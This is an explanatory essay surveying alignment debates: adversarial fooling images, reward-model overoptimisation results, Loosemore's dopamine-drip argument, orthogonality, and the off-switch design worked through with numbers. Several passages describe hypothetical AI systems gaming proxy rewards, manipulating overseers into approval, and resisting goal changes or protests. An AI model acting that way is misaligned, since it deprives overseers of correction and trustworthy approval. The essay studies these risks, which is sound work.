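Researchers can see how a search exploits an image classifier by keeping the network fixed and changing the picture to maximise the score for some category. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used an evolutionary search that started with random images, altered them, and kept any change that made the network more confident of some category. The networks became over 99% confident that some of these pictures showed a particular digit or object, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. A network trained to separate categories needs to learn only the features that distinguish them, so yellow and black stripes could be enough for it to classify a picture as a school bus.

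The researchers then added the fooling images to the training set as a separate category and retrained the networks. New fooling images became much harder to find for the photograph network, but for the handwritten-digit network the search kept succeeding after each round of retraining. So labelling drawn faces "not a smile" might help a lot or hardly at all once an optimiser is searching for the next mistake.

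Adversarial training makes the search part of the training. For each training picture, the computer looks for a small alteration that most worsens the network's answer, and the network then learns from the altered picture with its correct label. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry seeds and changed the pixels to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen category, such as dogs or birds. This time people could often recognise the category in the result.

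This is encouraging because the ugliness of the earlier pictures depends on how people train the network. But better training doesn't solve the designer's problem. If her classifier were trained this well, the search might return a beautiful portrait of a smiling woman instead of static, but it would still be a picture of a woman who doesn't exist.

### Grace's faces

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that learned concepts are usually close enough. She responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, which he supported with futures that lack one thing people care about, such as a future without boredom in which the same perfect moment repeats for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet a network that has learned to produce faces almost never leaves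 out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a philosopher writing down human values from memory might leave one out. Grace shows eight machine-made portraits, all normal, though she says she once saw one whose face was neon green goo.

She thinks a machine trained on human values might likewise end up a small distance from them, and that more data would make the distance smaller. She also can't think of a utility function that would be catastrophic yet close enough to a human one for a machine to have learned it by training. Would such a function value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy?

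Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was not persuaded. He wanted to see the picture that a network rates as the *most* face-like, and did not expect it to look human. Grace's portraits are samples, which a network produces by turning random numbers into a typical face. One commenter answered that the network still produces a normal face if you set those numbers to zero, the middle of their range. Others replied that this finds a highly typical face, while a machine trying to make something as face-like as possible would look for the image with the highest face-likeness score. According to one of them, the likeliest essay of a given length under a language model would be a single word repeated over and over, which nobody would submit as the best essay.

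Some face generators learn alongside a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell real faces from generated ones. A commenter predicted, without having tried it, that if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would learn to exploit the discriminator's mistakes and the faces would turn strange. Hibbard's two designs differ in much the same way, since the first froze the happiness recognizer and the second kept training it.

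Both sides are right about their own procedure, so the question is which procedure a capable machine would follow. Another commenter thought that agents do not normally look for whatever most excites their concepts. Someone who wants a good friend does not search the world for the object that most strongly triggers their sense of "friend", and a picture designed to excite a person's face-detecting cells as much as possible might be hideous too. People do seem to avoid this kind of search, but the designer has told her machine to carry it out. One of Grace's readers also noticed a weakness in the analogy, which is that anyone can see at a glance that a face is made of green goo, but people are much worse at seeing that a plan for the world has gone wrong.

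### Over-optimising a learned reward

Companies that train chatbots have run into a practical version of this problem. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to earn high rewards. The chatbot's training therefore optimises the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for human preference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because asking people is expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose at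 first and then fell.

One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. They measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward follows

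R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at d = α/2β. If the formula held that far, the gains would be gone by d = α/β, and beyond it the answers would be worse than the original ones. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The arithmetic above assumes independent normal errors, under which true value always rises with the score, so such errors can't produce a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Bigger proxies and more data both raised the peak in true value.

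The chatbot's size made little difference. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This doesn't support the idea that a cleverer optimiser automatically finds more loopholes, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for more capable ones.

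More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much human feedback it takes to raise the peak in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%.

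The formula comes from a simple model in which answers have normally distributed values and the optimiser learns about them only through comparisons. The maximum of many normal draws also grows at about this rate, so the researchers liken training a chatbot to picking the best of many such draws using noisy feedback. The trend held even when they reversed about a third of the labels. Their data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fits about as well. Under either formula, the benefit of additional feedback shrinks quickly. Their theorem sets an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how far true reward falls after the peak.

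Fresh feedback during training may help more than a bigger initial batch. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the proxy at regular intervals while the chatbot was learning. For reinforcement learning, their formula is R = d(α − β log d). Splitting the same distance d into k equal stages, each with an updated proxy, adds βd log k to the final reward. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The result modestly supports Hibbard's second design, as long as the people teaching the recognizer can still tell good results from bad.

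### Does the machine have to be a maximiser?

Grace doubts that useful machines will search as relentlessly as the argument requires. No physical system can compute which action maximises a utility function, so every real agent falls short, and some may do so by a wide margin. She imagines a robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that together keep a house tidy. Nothing in it looks for new ways to make a house count as tidy, so it could have a badly flawed concept of tidiness and never come across the flaw. She adds that if maximisers tend to produce nasty surprises, customers have a reason to buy machines that optimise less aggressively. One reply is that competition will favour the more goal-directed variants anyway.

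By this arithmetic, the amount of searching seems to matter more than whether the machine counts as a "maximiser". Picking the best of ten options is a very weak form of maximising, and it rarely finds the one-in-a-million mistake. A machine that accepts any good enough option can still go wrong if its bar is very high. The threshold process that Kwa and colleagues study accepts any option above the bar, and it still fails when the errors are heavy-tailed.

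The search can also happen during training, rather than in the finished machine. Training adjusted the chatbots in these experiments towards whatever the proxy rewarded, even though they weren't planning to exploit anybody. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that learn from human choices without a separate reward model. Grace's reflex robot would face the same risk if engineers had chosen its reflexes by trying billions of them and keeping those that scored best on a tidiness detector.

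The strongest formal argument for the worry relies on a very capable maximiser. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score, where the score depends only on outcomes. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. A robot acting at random will probably fall over and do no harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

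Their main theorem says how much information about the designer's preferences the score must contain for the agent to stay above a safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / a.

Here a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain, and D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an arbitrary goal would achieve. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that one safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them in case the first ones prove unattainable.

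The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which leaves out most of what machine learning does. The paper relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value and argues that the requirement stays just as large, but only if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If "everyone in the hospital recovers" counts as one group, however it happens, a capable agent can probably reach some outcome in it in almost any environment, so dividing by *a* barely raises the requirement. The paper explains clearly how competence could turn a harmless flaw into a disaster, but gives little evidence about how often it would.

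They also prove that, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy does better than an uninformed policy if the agent pursues it gently enough. Engineers often restrain a chatbot by penalising its KL divergence from the original model. The optimal model under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, much as the Outcome Pump reweights futures that might have happened anyway. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they suspected that other settings might change this.

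Heavy-tailed errors in the reward could defeat such a penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that a chatbot could behave normally almost all the time but occasionally produce an answer that wrongly receives an enormous score. If one reply in every 100,000 scores a million, it adds 10 to the average reward and barely changes the chatbot's overall behaviour. Capping the reward would prevent this.

Even when it works, the restraint relies on the original behaviour being acceptable and already including something close to what the designer wants. That is usually true for everyday questions, but less likely for a task like curing a disease that nobody knows how to treat. Marklund and colleagues point out that such tasks are a large part of the reason for building a superintelligence. To get the cure, the designer would have to let the machine search well beyond anything people have tried, where she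 has the least evidence that its concept of a healthy patient matches hers.

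## If a superintelligence knew what its designers meant, would it do it?

A machine clever enough to find that cure would presumably know what its designer meant by a healthy patient. It could read everything she had written on the subject and predict which results would horrify her, so we would naturally expect it to avoid them.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, tried to justify this expectation in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) by arguing that a superintelligence that harmed people by misreading its goal would have to contradict itself. The title refers to a *New Yorker* piece in which the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a similar example, in which a machine rewires people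 so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it had the same idea. He sided with Hibbard over the smiley faces for much the same reason.

### A contradiction in the machine

Loosemore's argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
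2. If its designers protest that a plan violates what they intended, their protest is evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. A machine that carries out the plan anyway treats its conclusion as beyond error.
4. No coherent system can treat its conclusions as beyond error while knowing that they are not.

So a machine that forces people onto the drip over their protests is incoherent, and Loosemore thinks a system with that flaw could hardly be an unstoppable superintelligence.

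He supports the first premise by describing limitations that a superintelligence would know it has. Many of its abstract concepts will have blurred boundaries, so it may reach a conclusion about "infelicity" without being able to point to an example and be sure that it is one. Its probabilities will contain errors. It will have to stop some searches when time runs out, and its conclusions may depend on exactly where it stopped. Engineers will also keep revising its reasoning software, sometimes with unexpected effects on long or very abstract chains of reasoning.

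Loosemore calls the attitude in the third premise the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he thinks people who believe the dopamine drip scenario take it for granted. He imagines the programmers explaining to the machine that a design error led it to this plan, and writes that the story only works if the machine replies "I don't care."

Loosemore also sees a clear statement of the doctrine in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which imagines a "Golem Genie" that will enforce whatever moral theory it receives throughout the universe. One of the genie's properties is "Literalness". It recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and so acts in ways that offend common sense. But this property concerns what the genie acts on, and a genie could follow a specification to the letter while doubting every factual belief it had.

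Loosemore rejects the charge that critics of the drip assume machines will share our morals. He insists that they need only point out the faulty logic. If he is right, even the pebble sorters' machine would have to take notice when the sorters objected to a heap of 8.

### Logic and swarms

Loosemore traces the doctrine to one style of AI design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system represents the world with symbols that have clear meanings, combines them into statements, and gives each statement a degree of truth. Its goals are also statements, and a separate part of the system breaks them into subgoals and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. If the goal statement is slightly wrong, nothing else in the system counteracts the error.

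His alternative is a "swarm relaxation" design, made of many small elements, most of which need not stand for anything in particular. Weak constraints link the elements, and each one keeps adjusting its state to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can, until the whole system settles. The system's motives work the same way as its thinking. The drip might satisfy a constraint about pleasure, but it would violate many others about choice, friendship and what people say they want, so the system would not settle on it.

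Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI that could function in the real world at a human level, whereas about seven billion people already existed, all of them swarm relaxation intelligences. He also predicted that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence.

The comparison with people is less comforting than Loosemore suggests. One reader replied that a fair number of the world's seven billion people will kill somebody for being inconvenient, although their brains are all very similar. A swarm also needs the right constraints, since a pebble sorter's brain could work by relaxation too and settle on a heap of 13. Neural networks are closer to Loosemore's swarms than to his logical systems. The CoinRun agent was a neural network with no goal statement for anyone to get wrong, and it still ran past the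 coin. But that agent was far too simple to understand a protest, so it doesn't test his claim about machines that can.

### The ghost and the checking code

Three years earlier, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* had described what Yudkowsky took to be the underlying mistake. He wrote that even competent programmers tend to picture an AI as a ghost in the machine, an agent that already has its own character, receives its code as instructions, and can reinterpret them if the programmer has made a mistake. But there is no such agent apart from the code. If the AI reviews and corrects its instructions, some other part of its code must make it do so and must determine what it counts as a correction.

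He had made the same point in an earlier essay, which Read the Sequences reproduces. However obvious or sensible a step seems to the programmers, the machine will take it only if the code they wrote and the information they let in cause it to. They don't have to write every decision themselves. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, found moves that its programmers could never have specified because their code made it search for good moves.

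Loosemore answered that this requires no ghost in the machine, because programmers could add "checking code" that compares what the machine is about to do with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that it can go wrong too. Programmers have long joked about a "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) instruction. Someone who tries to write one might instead write "maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code", which the machine might achieve most reliably by rewiring the programmers' brains.

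Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's example. "Get approval before you act" is a different rule from "get as much approval as possible", and under the first rule, rewiring somebody itself needs approval. But the first rule depends on what the machine counts as asking and as approval. It could describe the drip as a new treatment for unhappiness, get a yes, and have followed the rule as it interprets it.

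In a later discussion with readers, Loosemore suggested that the check could test whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan involved force, the machine would survey a sample of people first. He expected a swarm to classify psychological manipulation as "force" without special instructions, because the two concepts share so many features. A reader objected that the machine might have several concepts that match "forcing people" on every familiar example but differ on other cases, which is the same problem the designer had with "smile".

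### Can a goal be mistaken?

Loosemore posted a version of his paper on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Some readers there agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky or his colleagues believed it. In their account, the machine understands the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers regret the goal they gave it. It carries on because this conclusion gives it no information about how to achieve that goal.

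One of these readers, who worked on numerical optimisation, compared the drip to a weight-loss diet that the mathematician George Dantzig once tried to compute. The program recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, among other things. It had correctly solved the problem as Dantzig wrote it, which did not rule out that much vinegar. His wife Anne, who would have served the diet, could laugh and ignore the recommendation. The reader worried about programs that act before anyone can notice and reject an absurd result.

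Loosemore had also made an earlier argument that does not depend on the doctrine. He said that a machine confused enough to mistake a dopamine drip for happiness would be confused about everything else, including whether a million amps would fry its circuits, and so would never become powerful. But the two mistakes have different consequences. A machine that is wrong about electric current will fail at whatever it is trying to do, so it has a reason to correct itself. Being "wrong" about what its designers meant by happiness may not stop it from achieving any of its goals.

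Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew this distinction again in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first is defective by its own standards and has a reason to change, since almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions. The second has no such reason, though a person watching might call it defective too. When it examines its desire for cheesecakes, it finds that the desire leads to very large cheesecakes, which is what it wants.

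In the LessWrong discussion, Loosemore replied that his readers had misunderstood the doctrine. He had meant it as a label for a machine that sees overwhelming evidence that its plan conflicts with its goal statement and goes ahead anyway. One reader pointed out that the paper instead describes a machine that cannot consider that its reasoning might be unsound. The first machine knows its plan is dumb but feels compelled to carry it out, while the second thinks the plan is right. Loosemore saw no substantial difference and blamed the vagueness on the people who had proposed such machines.

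The difference matters because his charge of contradiction fits only the machine that can't doubt its conclusions. Whether the other machine contradicts itself depends on its goal. Three versions of the nanny's goal show how:

- "Make human brains resemble the state recorded in this data." Nothing anyone says about true happiness bears on this, so the machine can accept every word of the protest and continue.
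- "Do whatever the programmers say will make people happy." The machine can misunderstand its programmers and will want to correct that. But it has no reason to listen to anybody else, and it might accept an answer that it had tricked them into giving.
- "Find out what happiness is for people, and promote it." Here the protest is evidence about the goal itself, and a machine that ignored it would be failing by its own standards.

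Loosemore seems to have had the third kind of goal in mind, and his critics the first. One participant in the debate drew a similar distinction, noting that one side pictured a goal that already contains all the details, perhaps a petabyte of them, while the other pictured a goal whose details the machine still has to find out. Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is open in this way. He gives no good reason to think that every intelligent machine will have such a goal, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will, because a machine can pursue any of the three kinds of goal intelligently.

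A reader asked him what he would put at the top of the machine's goals instead. He suggested a long, deliberately vague statement of what friendliness involves, including advice not to go to extremes. But he doubted that goals written as sentences would work at all, and preferred to rely on a large number of constraints. The reader thought the statement came close to telling the machine to "do it right".

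Timing is also a problem, as a critic pointed out to Loosemore in 2013. Even if designers expect the machine to work out their preferences later, they have to instruct it to satisfy those preferences before it is clever enough to understand what they mean. Telling it to become friendly once it understands friendliness doesn't solve this, because the programmers must still give it signs by which to recognise friendliness. If one of those signs is slightly wrong, the machine will develop in the wrong direction. Once it is clever enough, it could explain exactly how they should have written its code, but it would have no reason to rewrite it.

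Deep learning has weakened this objection, since language models that aren't superintelligent already understand most everyday instructions. Engineers still have to get a model to act on what it understands, and it takes experiments to find out whether present models do.

### Intelligence and goals

Loosemore's critics assume that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still want something bizarre. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for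 complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

In *Orthogonality*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A person who has to sell cubes to feed her family can find clever ways to make more of them, and she won't stop just because cubes are boring. The same reasoning could run in a mind that makes cubes for no further purpose and acts directly on the results. Such a mind might know more about ethics than any human and get full marks on a written exam on it, but it would choose whichever actions led to the most cubes.

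Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the view that the thesis denies. On that view, an AI with the goal of making paperclips would reflect on the goal, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life instead. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall defended a version of this view, suggesting that our machines may be more moral than we are and citing as partial evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may be due to features of human brains and societies that a machine need not share. The pebble sorters made the same mistake when they generalised from their better educated civilisations.

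A more serious version relies on moral truth. If some things really are worth pursuing, a mind far more capable than ours should discover what they are and, if it is rational, pursue them. According to a summary of David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, much of the discussion of how to constrain AI assumes David Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence. If Immanuel Kant was right instead, we would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but they would be better the more rational it was. One defender of the argument from moral truth puts his confidence in the orthogonality thesis at only about 50%.

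Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong that a belief, even one about what is good, can't move anyone to act without some desire. If some moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a machine might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly while holding it, and Bostrom's thesis is about that kind of ability.

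This argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at planning. A follower of Kant could agree that such skill is compatible with any goal, but deny that it is enough for superintelligence. Perhaps superintelligence also requires a general sensitivity to reasons, including moral ones. I know of no demonstration either way, but a designer who relied on this would be risking a great deal on an unsettled question in philosophy.

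She would also need the moral truth to suit her. The defender who puts the probability at 50% uses pleasure as his example of something a superintelligence would recognize as worth pursuing. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a very powerful machine that valued only pleasure might fill space with tiny minds that repeat a single perfect experience forever. So a machine that converged on this moral truth might build something much like Marcus's drip, and it would have strong reasons to ignore any protests.

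The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't show that a machine will probably end up with a bad goal. Another of Bostrom's claims is more relevant to protests. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Knowing what its designers meant would then be useful to a machine with the wrong goal mainly for predicting what they might try to change. Bostrom lists some exceptions, including an agent with a final goal about what its own goals should be.

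### A machine that is unsure of its goal

In 2016 and 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed a design that resembles both this exception and the third version of the nanny's goal. The machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and treats her behaviour, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about them.

Suppose the machine could give people a drug that keeps them content. It is 90% confident that its designer would want this, in which case it counts the result as worth 10. If she would not want it, the result is worth −50. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine goes ahead at once, the expected value is

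0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

If the machine asks her first and she always answers correctly, it gets the 10 whenever she wants the drug and otherwise does nothing, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The machine does better by letting her stop it, without needing a separate rule about obedience.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 7.6, which is still better than going ahead. As the machine becomes more confident, the comparison changes:

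| Confidence that she wants the drug | Go ahead at once | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.00 | 9.00 | 7.60 |
| 99% | 9.40 | 9.90 | 8.86 |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

If the designer sometimes makes mistakes, the machine stops asking her once its confidence passes about 97.8%, because it then expects to lose more from her mistaken refusals than it gains from her correct ones.

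Suppose the machine is 99.9% confident that she wants the drug, which is odds of 999 to 1, and she protests anyway. A protest is nine times as likely if she doesn't want the drug as if she does, so the odds fall to 111 to 1, and the machine is still about 99% confident. It should stop only if its confidence drops below five in six, so it goes ahead. This machine satisfies Loosemore's demands, because it allows for being wrong and weighs her protest exactly as its own estimates require, but she still ends up on the drug. It would take three protests to stop it, and only if the machine treated them as independent.

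Critics of the design object that this deference lasts only until the machine thinks it has learned enough. If it has really learned what she wants, that is fine, since she would presumably want it to ignore her mistakes. The danger is that it becomes confident of something false. Its starting assumptions might leave out the possibility that people want contentment only when it comes from their own lives. Or it might misjudge how people express their wishes. If it thought she was as likely to protest when she wanted the drug as when she didn't, no number of protests would change its conclusion.

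*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, briefly makes this objection: asking questions to reduce the machine's uncertainty moves the problem to how it updates on the answers. It also gives some reason for hope. People want many complicated things, such as friendship, liberty and sweets, and the list would seem arbitrary to an alien. "Let yourself be steered by your creator" seems much simpler, and any alien that built an AI would want to know how to make it steerable. If so, designers would have less to specify than the whole of human values, although nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably steerable.

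Capping the machine's confidence would not reliably keep it asking, because the confidence level above which it stops asking depends on the stakes. A 97% cap would work in this example, where the machine values success at 10. If it valued success at 50, it would stop asking above 90%, and the same cap would not prevent that.

The design does have a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry about rewiring. If the machine alters her brain so that she is bound to say yes, her answer carries no information about what she wanted, so a machine that needs that information gains nothing by altering her. A machine that maximises her satisfaction has no such reason to leave her brain alone. But the protection depends on which of her preferences count. If the machine aims to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with, it might give her ones that are easier to satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine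 that rewires everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

A superintelligence may also find options so new that she has no answer to give, as the Greek labellers had none about Terri Schiavo.

### Would it repair itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine with a flawed goal would ever correct that goal by reflecting on it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they accept that an AI able to rewrite itself would probably do so, but argue that it would fix only what it regarded as flaws. People do sometimes become kinder as they grow wiser, which they attribute to motives those people already had, such as a desire for harmony that competes with spite. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined probably just becomes more dangerous.

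They also offer humanity as an example of a creature that knows what it was shaped to do but doesn't adopt that as its goal. Natural selection shaped us to spread our genes. We have known this for some time, yet hardly anyone responds by donating sperm or eggs as often as possible. When people reflect on what they want, they use the values they already have, and most would rather have a few children to love.

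The example of human evolution shows that a mind can learn what process produced its desires without adopting that process's criterion. But natural selection had no intention for us to disregard, and it can't notice a surprising result and step in, as engineers can by retraining a model.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if designers gave an AI some humanlike motives, it might remove them after reflection. Suppose an AI acquires something like human curiosity but is not fond of it. Once it can calculate directly how useful a piece of information will be, it may remove the impulse as a crude substitute for that calculation. They suggest that it could discard any traces of kindness in the same way, perhaps in a single afternoon.

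*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a fair complaint in its title, because much of their case depends on which goals training produces, and this argument about reflection does not settle that. If a machine judges its goals by the goals it already has, it should preserve good goals as well as bad ones. A machine that started out wanting people to be able to correct it would have a reason to keep that desire as it grew more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange and unintended desires instead, but they acknowledge that the orthogonality thesis doesn't address which goals are easy to instil. Researchers can partly check their prediction by looking at what training has produced so far.

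## What have language models shown?

The designer can now ask a machine how it would classify a drawn face instead of guessing. If she describes a planet covered in tiny grins to a chatbot and asks whether someone who wanted people to be happy had this in mind, it will very probably answer no. Language models therefore let her check separately whether a machine applies the word "happy" to the same things she does and whether it acts accordingly.

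### Barnett's argument

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some people argued that its sensible answers had refuted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The crude version of the argument was that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had said AI would not understand human values, GPT-4 plainly did, and they should admit their mistake. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful argument that year and urged readers not to confuse the two. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people and had said that making it care was a further problem.

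Barnett was interested in what he called value identification, a task that lies between understanding human values and caring about them. It means producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide this, since it might lie about what it knows or say nothing. With an explicit function, people can look up an outcome's rating themselves, and engineers could in principle use the function as a planning program's goal.

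He then gave evidence that MIRI had thought this task was hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In a talk that year, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for fictional AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

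Barnett thought GPT-4 would not flood the room. It usually does what people intend, even when they have said something slightly different, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the reply. He concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate value function, and that MIRI should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than it had before. By "adequate" he meant about as good as a human. He defended this standard with Yudkowsky's own story of the burning building, which requires all the judgements that "you would make". He argued that those judgements are already in your brain, so an ordinary person's judgement should be good enough.

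Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that it had solved value identification completely. He guessed that MIRI's researchers had gone wrong by expecting machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before they became superintelligent, too late for anyone to use that understanding.

### The replies

Soares replied that GPT-4's answers had not surprised him. He remembered talking in late 2021 or early 2022 to people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He had predicted that the models would do no worse on these than on other questions. He counted GPT-4's answers as weak evidence because an observation that someone confidently expected shouldn't change their mind much.

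That is a fair point about GPT-4, but it doesn't answer Barnett's question, which covered the whole period from 2007 to 2023. As another participant pointed out, GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Soares might have learned most of the lesson from it and had little left to learn from GPT-4. His prediction shows what he believed in 2021, but Barnett was asking about the talks and papers of 2016 and 2017.

Soares's more substantial objection was that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the result would still be good after a powerful search had pushed them to an extreme. He thought it was never working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. A person can answer many dilemmas like this well without being able to find those concepts. Barnett replied that if ordinary people can single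 out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too, and he asked for a prediction of something in this area that people can do but models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028.

Soares denied that ordinary people could do it, at least directly. He also considered a model trained only on text from 1990 or earlier and asked what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that the next few models would come up with an indirect answer such as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which tells the machine to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He thought this prediction tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

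Yudkowsky wrote, more bluntly, that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He considers it straightforward to get a pattern into a machine's predictions but hard to get it into the machine's preferences. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because it makes the second task harder. A designer with only an unreliable method for putting anything into a machine's preferences is more likely to go wrong with something intricate than with something simple.

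Barnett's supporters answered that the designer no longer has to transmit anything intricate, because she can just tell the machine to call GPT and ask it what is good. A defender of MIRI replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short an instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. The comparison is not quite fair, because a stranger on the telephone doesn't know the situation and can't keep up with a machine that makes thousands of decisions a minute. A language model built into the machine could have the same information as the machine and answer every time.

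But another weakness of the short instruction is that a planner would search for whatever GPT rates most highly. Past a certain point, that search could make the outcomes worse, as it did for the chatbots that Gao and colleagues trained.

Another commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". In his view, Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would conclude after long reflection, with new ideas and arguments. GPT-4 can supply the first kind, and so can almost anybody. Working out the second kind would take a lot of original moral thinking, which he compared to making scientific discoveries and thought was far beyond GPT-4. He also wasn't sure the second definition was coherent.

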